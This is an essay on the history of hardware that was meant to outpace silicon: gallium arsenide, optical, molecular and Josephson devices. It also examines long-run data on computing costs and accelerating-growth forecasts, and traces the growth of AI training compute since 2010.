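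Making gates five times as fast can make a computer only about twice as fast, because signals still take just as long to travel through the wiring. If the wiring takes up 40 percent of each cycle, as in Hayakawa's figure, and the gates take up the other 60 percent, the faster gates need only 12 percent of the original cycle time. The new cycle then lasts 52 percent as long as the old one, so the computer is 1.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast gates could make it only 2.5 times as fast.

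Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose gallium arsenide for the Cray-3. His company, Cray Research, decided in 1989 to stop funding the risky project and spun it off as Cray Computer Corporation. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory ordered the first machine for $30 million, with delivery due in 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray* reported that Livermore cancelled the order after Cray Computer missed a deadline for some intermediate tests, and bought a similarly priced machine from Cray Research.

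The Cray-3 did work, and its clock speed of about 500 megahertz was fast for the time. But it needed a huge number of chips, because each gallium arsenide chip held comparatively few circuits. The Computer History Museum's *Cray-3 CPU section* describes processor "bricks" with 32 modules of 1,024 chips each, and up to eight bricks in a machine, or about 262,000 chips at most. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) received a Cray-3 on loan, and its *Cray Computer Corporation* notes that the machine gave off enough heat to warm six houses. Cray Computer Corporation filed for bankruptcy in March 1995 with debts of $18.8 million, after $20 million of new investment fell through (Los Angeles Times (1995)). Two other supercomputer makers had recently filed for bankruptcy too, so a weak market probably contributed to the failure along with gallium arsenide.

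Silicon's advantage was that its makers could fit far more circuitry on one chip. In 1984 Seitz and Matisoo predicted that once silicon transistors shrank to a quarter of a micron, 10 to 20 chips would be enough for a machine like the Cray-1, which used about 300,000 circuit packages. Chips with features of that size were in production by 1997. In *On Some Modern Uses of the Electron in Logic and Memory*, the physicist Alan Fowler credits silicon's success largely to its oxide, a stable, glassy layer that insulates the circuit, keeps out impurities and serves as a stencil for the next manufacturing step. Gallium arsenide has no comparable oxide of its own, and makers struggled to produce large circuits from it.

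### Computing with light and with molecules

In January 1990 AT&T's Bell Laboratories showed a crude processor made of lasers, lenses and prisms. Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light* said it could lead to computers 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the best supercomputers. But Alan Huang, the engineer in charge, told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that it was "not quite the 'Second Coming,'" and expected the first uses to be in telephone equipment. His team gave no date for a full computer and said only that practical use was years away.

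The optical switches were not especially fast. They could turn on and off once per nanosecond, whereas the silicon gates in large computers already had delays of half a nanosecond or less in 1984. The promised gain came mainly from processing many beams of light at once.

Some of Huang's colleagues thought the idea was nonsense and told him so. At one of his talks, Stuart Personick, a vice president at the telephone research company Bellcore, stood up, accused him of being either incredibly stupid or deliberately misleading, and walked out (The Scientist's *Alan Huang Lights Up Bell's Computers*).

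The basic difficulty with optical computing is that a gate has to control other gates, but light beams normally pass through each other. According to Fowler, each gate must drive several others, and its output must return to a standard level so that small errors don't build up over many steps. Transistors do both easily, whereas making one light beam control another takes special materials and high intensities. Optical devices were also much larger than transistors. According to Scientific American's *Light-Powered Computers Brighten AI's Future*, Bell Labs and others "spent a fortune" on optical parts from the 1960s onwards, but nobody developed an optical equivalent of the transistor.

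Molecular electronics attracted great excitement between about 1999 and 2002. A single molecule that can switch is far smaller than any transistor, so a chip might hold vastly more of them. In 2001 the journal *Science* named molecule-sized circuits its breakthrough of the year. Some of the most striking results came from Jan Hendrik Schön at Bell Labs, but in September 2002 an investigating committee found that he had fabricated or manipulated data. Other groups did honest work, but a molecular switch must meet the same requirements as an optical one, and Fowler had already judged in 1997 that such switches were unsuited to mass use in logic. Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist and sceptic of molecular electronics, wrote in 2008 that no solid-state rival of the transistor had appeared in four decades.

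### The moving target

Silicon keeps improving while engineers develop a new device, so the device has to beat the silicon of its launch year. If silicon's performance doubles every two years, a rival that is ten times faster in the laboratory loses its lead after about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years. If the rival takes ten years to reach the market, silicon is 32 times faster by then, and the rival is about a third as fast as silicon.

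| Years from laboratory to market | Improvement in silicon | Speed of the rival at launch, if it began ten times faster | Starting lead needed to launch at twice silicon's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 2.5 times silicon | 8 times |
| 6.6 | 10 times | Equal to silicon | 20 times |
| 10 | 32 times | About a third of silicon | 64 times |
| 16 | 256 times | About a 26th of silicon | 512 times |

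The table treats performance as a single number, but the speed of one switch improves more slowly than overall performance. Fowler reported in 1997 that the features on a chip had been halving in size about every five years. Each halving roughly doubled the speed of a transistor and let three or four times as many fit into the same space. At that rate, a tenfold lead in switching speed lasts almost 17 years. But multiplying speed by the number of transistors gives a six- to eightfold gain every five years, or a doubling in less than two years. A computer built from faster switches that are hard to pack together therefore quickly falls behind silicon, even while each of its switches is still faster.

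IBM's Josephson gates are an extreme example, since silicon chips took about 25 years, until the early 2000s, to match their switching delay. This lead did not help, because nobody could build the memory or run the whole machine at close to the speed of its gates.

A rival could also keep its lead by improving as fast as silicon, so Pugh's committee had to ask whether Josephson chips could improve faster. Noise and the reset problem made that unlikely. One part of the gate delay also shrank only with the square root of the feature size, so making everything ten times smaller would shorten that part only about threefold. At best, the Josephson computer offered a one-time jump in performance followed by slower growth. A threefold jump equals a little over three years of progress if silicon performance doubles every two years. People at IBM could think the project worthwhile without expecting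 a lasting change in the growth rate, but the press often wrote as if a new era were starting.

Silicon chipmakers also had a financial advantage, because they paid for each new generation with sales of the last one and spread the cost over enormous numbers of chips. A rival could do the same only if it found early customers. Seitz and Matisoo pointed out that nobody would refrigerate a single Josephson chip to four degrees above absolute zero, so the first product had to be a complete computer. Shalf and Leland (2015), in *Computing beyond Moore's Law*, conclude that silicon's steady doubling and its economies of scale together proved unbeatable outside fairly narrow niches.

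The rivals did very well in those niches. Gallium arsenide and related materials emit light far more efficiently than silicon, so manufacturers used them for light-emitting diodes and the lasers in fibre-optic links. Their speed also made them useful in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones. Josephson junctions became the key component of extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, and a sensor design from IBM's project was still standard 30 years later. In each case the new device did something that silicon did badly or couldn't do at all, so it didn't have to keep up with silicon's steady improvement.

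### What these histories leave out

Famous failures are a biased sample, because a large project that collapses leaves archives, memos and press cuttings, while a replacement that works soon looks like ordinary progress. In the 1970s, for example, memory chips replaced the tiny magnetic rings that computers had used for storage. CMOS then replaced the bipolar transistor, which had dominated fast computing for decades. Bipolar circuits were about five times faster at the same feature size, but CMOS won because it used far less power and fit many more transistors on a chip.

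Neither success made computing speed up beyond its trend. By the 1980s bipolar chips were reaching a limit on how much heat they could give off, and Shalf and Leland credit the change to CMOS with allowing the trend to continue for another two decades. A new device can therefore succeed completely without changing the trend, as Solomonoff expected when he assumed that one technology after another would keep costs falling. The failures show that overtaking silicon was hard while silicon was improving, but they are weaker evidence about a device that arrives once silicon has stalled.

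*The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip*, published in Scientific American around 2015, reported that IBM was investing $3 billion in possible successors to silicon. Graphene transistors had run hundreds or thousands of times faster than the best silicon ones in the laboratory, but they would not switch off properly. IBM's simulations suggested that carbon nanotubes could improve speed or energy use fivefold. Supratik Guha, a research director at IBM, thought engineers had two or three years to learn how to make uniform nanotubes and place billions of them in neat rows. They missed that deadline, but the goal was to carry on from silicon when it reached its limits, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed prediction that computing would speed up beyond its trend.

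The sceptics also look wiser in hindsight than they were. Keyes and his IBM colleague Rolf Landauer later became famous for doubting exotic devices, but in 1975 Keyes called Josephson technology the most likely candidate for a much larger and faster computer. Mody concludes that both men were unconvinced but open to persuasion. After the cancellation, Keyes wrote that such limits "must be discovered by expensive experience". Fowler was pessimistic about most of the rivals, but he also worried that big companies had become so good at finding reasons not to work on new technologies that they might never find a replacement.

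### The rivals in 2026

As of October 2026, silicon still runs nearly all general-purpose computing. Superconducting logic still has supporters, and an assessment for the NSA, published by the US computing research office NITRD, called a newer version viable but government funding crucial. This version avoids the reset problem by storing each bit as a single pulse of magnetic flux, but large, fast memories remain difficult to build. Josephson junctions are now used more prominently in the quantum computers of IBM and others. These machines could in theory solve certain problems that ordinary computers can't, but Shalf and Leland did not consider them a suitable replacement for digital computers in the work those already do well. Optical computing has shifted from general-purpose machines to the arithmetic of neural networks. In 2024 Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could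 Light-Based Chips Help?* described an optical system that could run models 25,000 times larger than earlier optical chips could, though converting signals between electronics and light still takes a lot of energy. In Galileo Unbound's *Twenty Years at Light Speed*, a physicist who had thought in 2001 that all-optical computing was about 20 years away still put it about 20 years away two decades later.

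## Long data series on chips and computers

No new device replaced silicon, but computing could still have sped up beyond its trend if silicon chips had improved at a rising rate. In the late 1990s, several well-known researchers believed this was happening. They had gathered the prices and speeds of machines going back to about 1900, and the points curved upward on a logarithmic scale.

### Curves that bent upward

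Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted how much computing power $1,000 bought, using data on 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. He found that this amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He saw a hint in the graph that the doubling time would shrink further.

Moravec's explanation was partly economic. Personal computers created a huge and competitive market, and engineers with powerful workstations automated more and more of the design work. A new generation of computer took two years to reach the market at the start of the 1980s and less than nine months by the late 1990s. He also expected components that exploit quantum effects to gradually replace ordinary transistors, which might steepen the curve again.

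He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS to do the work of a human retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. He predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) drew a similar curve through 49 machines and found a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. In his view, each technology improves quickly, reaches its limit and is replaced by the next. The integrated circuit was the fifth such technology, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected it to reach its limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

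Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, showed a third version in *What Next?* (Gray, 1999), his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He drew three straight lines, with a doubling every seven years up to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year since. He was more cautious than the other two, promising only several more years at the current pace. He said progress seemed to be accelerating, but people disagreed about whether it would continue.

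Moravec was one of Gray's three sources, so Gray's graph is not independent evidence. Gray also credited part of the yearly doubling in large computer systems to software, which improved by 40 percent a year. Hardware improved by 60 percent a year, which means it doubled about every 18 months.

### A formula for a rising growth rate

Kurzweil described his curve as a double exponential, which means that the growth rate itself grows by a constant percentage each year. This is a kind of super-exponential growth, since the doubling time keeps getting shorter, but unlike the population formula of 1960 it never reaches infinity. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his fit to the twentieth-century data is

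log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The doubling time in this formula is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. It falls to 11 months by 2023 and 8 months by 2049.

The formula also explains how a long series can bend upward while each recent decade looks straight. Over the whole century, a straight line from the 1900 value to the 2000 value passes about 140 times too high in 1950. Over ten years, the growth rate rises by only 13 percent, and the curve stays within about 9 percent of a straight line. Different tests of the same computers often disagree by more than that, so nobody could have confirmed or refuted the formula from the 1990s alone.

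Kurzweil's book of 2005 has an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), that derives the curve from a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers and N the resources that people devote to computing. Then

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge. In the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to all the computing that people pay for. Together they give computing power a percentage growth rate of c₁c₂N, where N is the resources spent on computing. This rate is constant if N is fixed, and it rises only because Kurzweil also assumes that N grows exponentially. The equations imply that doubling N doubles the growth rate, and economists later collected data that bear on this implication.

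### What $1,000 bought two decades later

In 2001 Kurzweil expected that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of one human brain's capacity. In 2005 he halved that estimate but kept the date.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion ordinary (single-precision) operations per second. That is 52 trillion per $1,000, nearly 400 times less than the 2001 target. But Kurzweil had assumed that from 2000 computers would mostly do the simpler calculations of neural networks, which would be at least 100 times cheaper. With that allowance, the card falls short by a factor of about four.

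The allowance is a one-time increase that comes from counting an easier kind of calculation. Without it, computing would have had to double about 23 times in 23 years to get from his formula's value for 2000 to his target, which is the yearly pace he said was already under way. With it, ordinary computing needed only about 16 doublings, or one every 17 months. The card represents about 14 doublings since 2000, or one every 19 months, whereas under the formula there would have been 22. Part of the gain in those 14 came from a one-time switch from general-purpose processors to graphics processors.

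Moravec's date looks better. The card's 83 trillion operations per second correspond to 83 million MIPS, close to his 100 million seven years before his date. This comparison favors his prediction, because a graphics processor reaches such speeds only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once. Moravec rated the chess computer Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 for anything else.

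Moravec's date didn't depend on a rising growth rate either. In 1990, $1,000 bought one MIPS, so 100 million MIPS at that price was 26.6 doublings away. Doubling every year would have reached it in 2016 or 2017, and doubling every 18 months would reach it in 2030. Someone who expected only the pace of the 1980s to continue would have chosen much the same date. So the approximate success of his forecast isn't evidence that the doubling time kept shrinking.

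### One smooth bend or several straight lines

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus tested statistically for changes in the slope of the trend. He compiled data on 253 computing devices, from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006, and estimated what a standard amount of computation cost on each, including interest, depreciation and running costs. His unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He found that the cost of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

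Nordhaus fitted a line whose slope could change every ten years from 1945. Two of the changes, in 1945 and 1985, were clear accelerations. In a separate test for when the early trend broke, 1944 fitted best, although the neighbouring years fitted nearly as well.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this approach to 2022 using processor chips instead of whole computers. They combined scores from industry-standard performance tests with launch prices, and added a second series for graphics processors. Chip prices and computer prices can change at different rates, so the two studies don't form one continuous series. The halving times below are calculated from their estimated rates.

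| Period | What the study priced | Time for the cost of computation to halve | Kurzweil's formula, mid-period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
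| 1995–2006 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 2000–2005 | General-purpose processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 2005–2015 | General-purpose processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 3.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | General-purpose processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 21 years | 1.0 years |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
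| 2015–2022 | Graphics processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 3.7 years | 1.0 years |

The measured halving times lengthened for three decades after the war, dropped sharply around 1985 and lengthened again after 2005. Part of the 1985 drop looks like recovery from a decade of unusually slow progress that Nordhaus could not explain. From 1975 to 1995, the cost halved about every 1.4 years on average, only a little faster than in the first decade after the war. But the fast pace continued after 1995, so some of the acceleration lasted for about two decades.

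The size of the 1985 change is uncertain because Nordhaus had to change his measure of performance at about that time. He used a formula based on features such as memory and calculation time for machines up to about 1975, and test programs for later ones. The choice of tests can greatly affect the measured rate of improvement. For the same 30 personal computers over 11 months, one set of tests gave an improvement of 38 percent a year and another gave 24 percent.

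The data from before 1945 are worse, and the upward bend depends heavily on them. Nordhaus considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 early machines, and some estimates of early performance differed by a factor of three. In his data, the machines of 1900 to 1939 were only about five times cheaper than computing by hand, and the fitted cost hardly falls before 1945. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years over much of the same period, and Gray put it at seven. If Nordhaus is right, the curve turns sharply in the 1940s, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators, instead of bending smoothly across the century.

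A later statistical study supported the idea of a bend. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six data series on storage, communication and the speed of computation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They rejected plain exponential growth in all six but could not reject super-exponential growth, in which doubling times shrink.

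This result is solid evidence against a single straight line, but weaker evidence for a smooth curve. A broken line, with one slope up to 1944 and a steeper one afterwards, would also fail a test for constant growth, and a double exponential could fit it fairly well. A smooth curve implies that growth will keep speeding up by itself, whereas a broken line implies that it will stay at its latest rate until something as important as the electronic computer arrives. The years since 2000 fit the broken line much better, although the latest change in slope was downward.

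Some of the same researchers later studied a much wider range of technologies and found that costs generally fell at roughly constant yearly rates. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared this pattern with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The two rules predicted costs almost equally well because production was also growing exponentially, which makes the rules equivalent. If Wright's law describes the real cause, a lasting boom in production should make costs fall faster, so rising demand could push prices below their past trend without any new invention. Forecasting twice as far ahead made the typical error, on a logarithmic scale, about four times as large.

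### Chips in the 1990s

The computers in Nordhaus's data show no acceleration in 1995. Their cost fell slightly more slowly afterward than in the decade before, though the difference could be chance. Chip prices did begin to fall faster, and this is the clearest case of a real acceleration in hardware progress since the microprocessor appeared.

Chip prices, adjusted for performance, began to fall considerably faster around 1995. The economist Dale Jorgenson, in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy* (2001), linked this to a change in the industry's schedule. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around a shared roadmap that set when each new generation of manufacturing equipment should be ready. In the mid-1990s the interval between generations fell from three years to two.

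Each generation of chips roughly halves the area of a transistor. The number of transistors on a given area therefore grows by 26 percent a year if a new generation arrives every three years, and by 41 percent if one arrives every two years, which is a true change in the slope of the trend. If processing a square centimetre of silicon costs the same throughout, the cost of a transistor falls by 21 percent a year with the three-year interval and by 29 percent with the two-year interval.

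The number of transistors on leading processors, the quantity Moore originally tracked, shows no such change. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, also by Jorgenson, compares the first microprocessor of 1971, with 2,300 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of November 2000, with 42 million. Intel's first Pentium, from 1993, had 3.1 million, so the count doubled about every two years both before and after it. The faster schedule made transistors smaller and quicker sooner, but chipmakers could use this to make chips cheaper and raise clock speeds instead of increasing transistor counts.

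A shorter schedule accounts for only part of the change in prices, because a price also includes the maker's profit. Suppose that a chip's cost halves every two years, a fall of 29 percent a year, and that its maker charges three times the cost. If competition reduces this markup to twice the cost over three years, the price falls by 38 percent a year. If the markup recovers over the next three years, the price falls by only 19 percent a year. A graph of prices would show a speed-up and then a slowdown, although the technology had improved at the same pace.

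Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that the changes in how fast chip prices fell were statistically significant, and that both profit margins and costs had contributed to them. The faster fall in costs in the mid-1990s probably reflected faster technical progress. Costs fell more slowly again after 2001, but they found no matching slowdown in the technology. They advised researchers not to infer the pace of technical progress from chip prices or costs, even over moderately long periods.

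Some of the boom also came from how statisticians measured it. Coyle and Hampton describe a newer index by Byrne and colleagues that counts the transistors on different types of chip. It shows a smaller boom in the 1990s than the official figures do, and a smaller slowdown from the late 2000s. The acceleration was real but smaller than prices suggested. It raised the growth rate from one constant level to another, with no sign that each speed-up was leading to the next.

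### How the acceleration faded

When Moravec wrote, major newspapers and magazines had recently warned that chip progress might end in only a decade because of leaking current and heat buildup. He pointed out that engineers had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, just before progress sped up. The newer warnings proved partly right. The typical clock speed in Nordhaus's data rose from 8 million cycles a second in the 1980s to 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in the early 2000s, then stalled around 2004 to 2006.

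Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. This helps when a job divides into parts that can run at the same time, but does much less for a single long calculation. Coyle and Hampton's results for integer arithmetic show the difference:

| Period | Halving time for one task at a time | Halving time for many tasks at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |
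| 2005–2015 | 4.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 2015–2022 | 12.5 years (could be no decline) | 5.9 years |

Progress slowed on both measures. The 21-year halving time in the earlier table exaggerates the slowdown after 2015, because it includes a test of single calculations with decimals on which the cost rose by 15 percent a year. Without that test, the average halving time is about eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI may have pushed up the price of chips that do well on that test, and that pandemic shortages may have added to the slowdown, though it began earlier. In their estimates, costs were already falling less than half as fast after 2005 as before, and the change was statistically significant on three of the four tests, although they date the slowdown only to the mid-2010s in their summary.

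Economists disagreed about how serious the earlier part of the slowdown was. According to the official US producer price index, processor prices fell by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, but David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel thought a change in Intel's pricing had distorted this figure. Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope for Better Economic Times Ahead* explains that after 2006 Intel began to keep a chip's price nearly unchanged for as long as it was on sale. An index that tracks the same chip's price from month to month then records little change, even if each new chip offers far more for the money.

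The World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015) reports that the researchers' preferred index fell by 43 percent a year over the same period. This index compares only the launch prices of successive chips, adjusted for performance. A second method that used a wider set of prices showed a fall of 22 percent a year, which *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* describes as somewhat slower than before but still substantial. Prices halve every 1.2 years at the 43 percent rate and every 2.8 years at the 22 percent rate, compared with every 8.3 years at the rate given earlier.

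The middle estimate seems the most plausible. It agrees with Coyle and Hampton's separate data, in which the cost of running many tasks at once fell by about 22 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. The official index therefore overstated the slowdown, but the slowdown was real. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who has long studied the chip industry, agrees, and thinks it spread from chips to computers and may have held back American productivity.

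### More research for the same doubling

The long series record how fast hardware improved, but not how much research that took. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared the steady growth in transistor density with the research effort behind it, which they estimated by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Keeping density doubling at the same rate took about 18 times as much research in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research effort doubled about every ten years.

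Transistor density kept growing at about the same rate while resources increased 18-fold, which is strong evidence against the model in Kurzweil's appendix. In that model, the growth rate rises in proportion to the resources, so growth should have become 18 times faster. Solomonoff's 1985 equations contain the same assumption, with the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers.

The finding also bears on whether each improvement gets harder as fast as the designers get better, a question that Good and his successors left open. For four decades the difficulty of doubling transistor density rose about as fast as research effort did. This doesn't rule out a breakout driven by artificial researchers, but they would have to increase total research effort by much more than a factor of two per decade, because that increase was only enough to keep density doubling at a steady rate.

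### Chips for artificial intelligence

Graphics processors have improved faster than general-purpose processors, but not faster than the old trend. Coyle and Hampton used data on 470 graphics processors from the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that the cost of a calculation halved every 2.1 years up to 2015 and every 3.7 years from then until 2022. It fell about 70-fold in 16 years, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives a 56,000-fold fall.

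A more recent forecast by Kurzweil looks no better. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again within 25 years. That requires a doubling every ten months. Steady growth at that rate would have produced a gain of about 48,000-fold by 2022, just over halfway to his date. At Coyle and Hampton's rates, the gain for graphics processors was about 27-fold.

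A shift from one kind of chip to the other can make computing as a whole appear to speed up even if neither kind improves any faster. Coyle and Hampton combined the two kinds under different assumptions about the share of graphics processors by 2022. The cost of computation halved every 16 years after 2015 if that share was 5 percent, and every 3.6 years if it was 50 percent. The gain from such a shift is large but ends once most of the work has moved.

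Chipmakers often advertise much faster progress. Under "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, the performance of graphics processors doubles about every 1.08 years. But this rule leaves out price, and the measured speedup also depends on what counts as an operation. AI programs can work with shorter, less precise numbers, which a chip processes faster. Nvidia rates its B200 of 2024 at 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as its H100 of 2022, partly because the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. That is a doubling about every 20 months, before allowing for the B200's higher price. Comparing the B200's 4-bit operations with the H100's 16-bit ones gives a gain of about ninefold, but most of the difference comes from the shorter numbers.

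## The break that came from spending: training compute since 2010

Chips improved no faster in the 2010s than before, but around 2010 the compute used to train AI systems began to grow several times faster than it had over the previous half century. It has kept growing at about that pace. Researchers agree that growth sped up but disagree about exactly when and by how much.

### Why the estimates differ

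In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and usually assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed within about 7 percent. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, a doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, it would have grown only about sevenfold. An addendum with data back to 1959 showed that compute doubled about every two years until 2012.

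In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They chose systems that were highly cited, set a record or mattered historically, and left out a few that used unusually little computation. They also found a break, but with slower growth after it than earlier work had reported.

| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
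|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 | 1952–2010 | 21 months |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary systems | 72 | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | 16 | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |

The two groups mostly agree about the years they both cover. Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 3.7 months when they used only their data from AlexNet to AlphaZero, which came out at the end of 2017. The explanation they prefer for the fast pace is that a few companies began far more expensive projects in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. These projects used roughly a hundred times as much computation as ordinary systems of the same date.

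On that reading, OpenAI's line combines a change in slope with a jump in level. Doubling every six months for just over five years gives about 10 doublings, and a hundredfold jump adds between six and seven. Together that makes about 17 doublings in 62 months, an average of one every 3.6 months, although nothing grew steadily at that rate. But Sevilla and colleagues chose the very large systems partly by eye and say they aren't confident that these form a separate group. The systems may instead follow a single trend that slowed after 2017.

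The earlier change, around 2010, looks like a bend in the trend line, with no visible jump. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates and found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Among models that ranked in the top ten when they came out, growth was faster until about 2018 and roughly fourfold a year after that. Epoch also tested whether the top-ten models followed a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and it fitted worse than a plain exponential in all of about a thousand resamplings of the data. Training compute therefore broke from its old trend, but its doubling time has not kept shrinking since.

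### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings a year, and the improvement in chips per dollar accounts for 0.58 of them. The remaining 1.75 doublings, about three quarters of the growth, must come from increasing spending by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

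With a fixed budget, training compute would double every 21 months, the same pace Sevilla and colleagues found for the decades before 2010. The faster growth since then has come from extra spending.

The example combines two slightly different periods, and the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar is uncertain, plausibly 36 to 66 percent. That range puts the share from better value somewhere between a fifth and a third. The gain was also uneven, as performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Estimates of what developers spent are roughly consistent with the calculation. Epoch puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1.

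Epoch AI divides the growth in compute for the largest training runs since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the chips have become 1.41 times as fast, their number has grown 1.69-fold and the runs have become 1.53 times as long. Measured in doublings, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Faster chips also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

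Developers can't keep making training runs longer, because a run that takes too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027. After that, keeping up the same growth in training compute would take even more chips.

The supply of chips is another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on computing, which covers more than training, is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects the top companies may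 hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production. Yearly investment in AI is already approaching a trillion dollars, so speeding up production enough to compensate would require dramatic economic changes.

### A break that the famous forecasts missed

Graphics processors were already on sale for computer games, and researchers had trained neural networks on them by 2006 at the latest, so no new device caused the break. AlexNet used only two of them. OpenAI gave some of the credit to better hardware, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most large projects used one to eight chips between 2012 and 2014, and ten to a hundred over the next two years.

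Self-improving machines didn't cause the break either. One of OpenAI's 15 systems searched automatically for better neural networks, testing 12,800 designs. But people decided to give it 800 chips for four weeks, and the search used computing power without adding to the supply.

Epoch suggests that AI experiments before 2018 were small compared with what existing computers could handle. Once neural networks had shown good results, researchers could scale up quickly by using more of those machines, until the largest runs needed purpose-built clusters. Epoch isn't confident in this explanation, but it would account for both the sudden growth and the later slowdown among the largest models.

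None of the well-known predictions from Good to Kurzweil describes a break caused by higher spending. Moravec's and Kurzweil's main graphs showed how much computing power $1,000 would buy, so they could not show the effect of spending more. Solomonoff assumed the same budget every year, and Kurzweil let resources grow only to explain falling prices. Hanson came closest, but he expected old methods to get more computing power from cheaper hardware rather than bigger budgets.

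Someone less famous may have predicted the break in training compute. But OpenAI's analysis, which made the new pace widely known, appeared about six years after AlexNet, when the break had already happened.

### What happened to the 3.4-month pace

OpenAI stopped short of firmly predicting that the pace would continue, writing that the trend could last several more years and that nobody should be confident it would stop soon. But by its own figures, the largest runs then used hardware worth a few million dollars, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. If training compute doubled every 3.4 months while a dollar bought twice as much every two years, the hardware for a single run would have cost a trillion dollars by about 2024. Carey (2018), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts two months after OpenAI's post, warned that experiments growing so fast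 would quickly become unaffordable.

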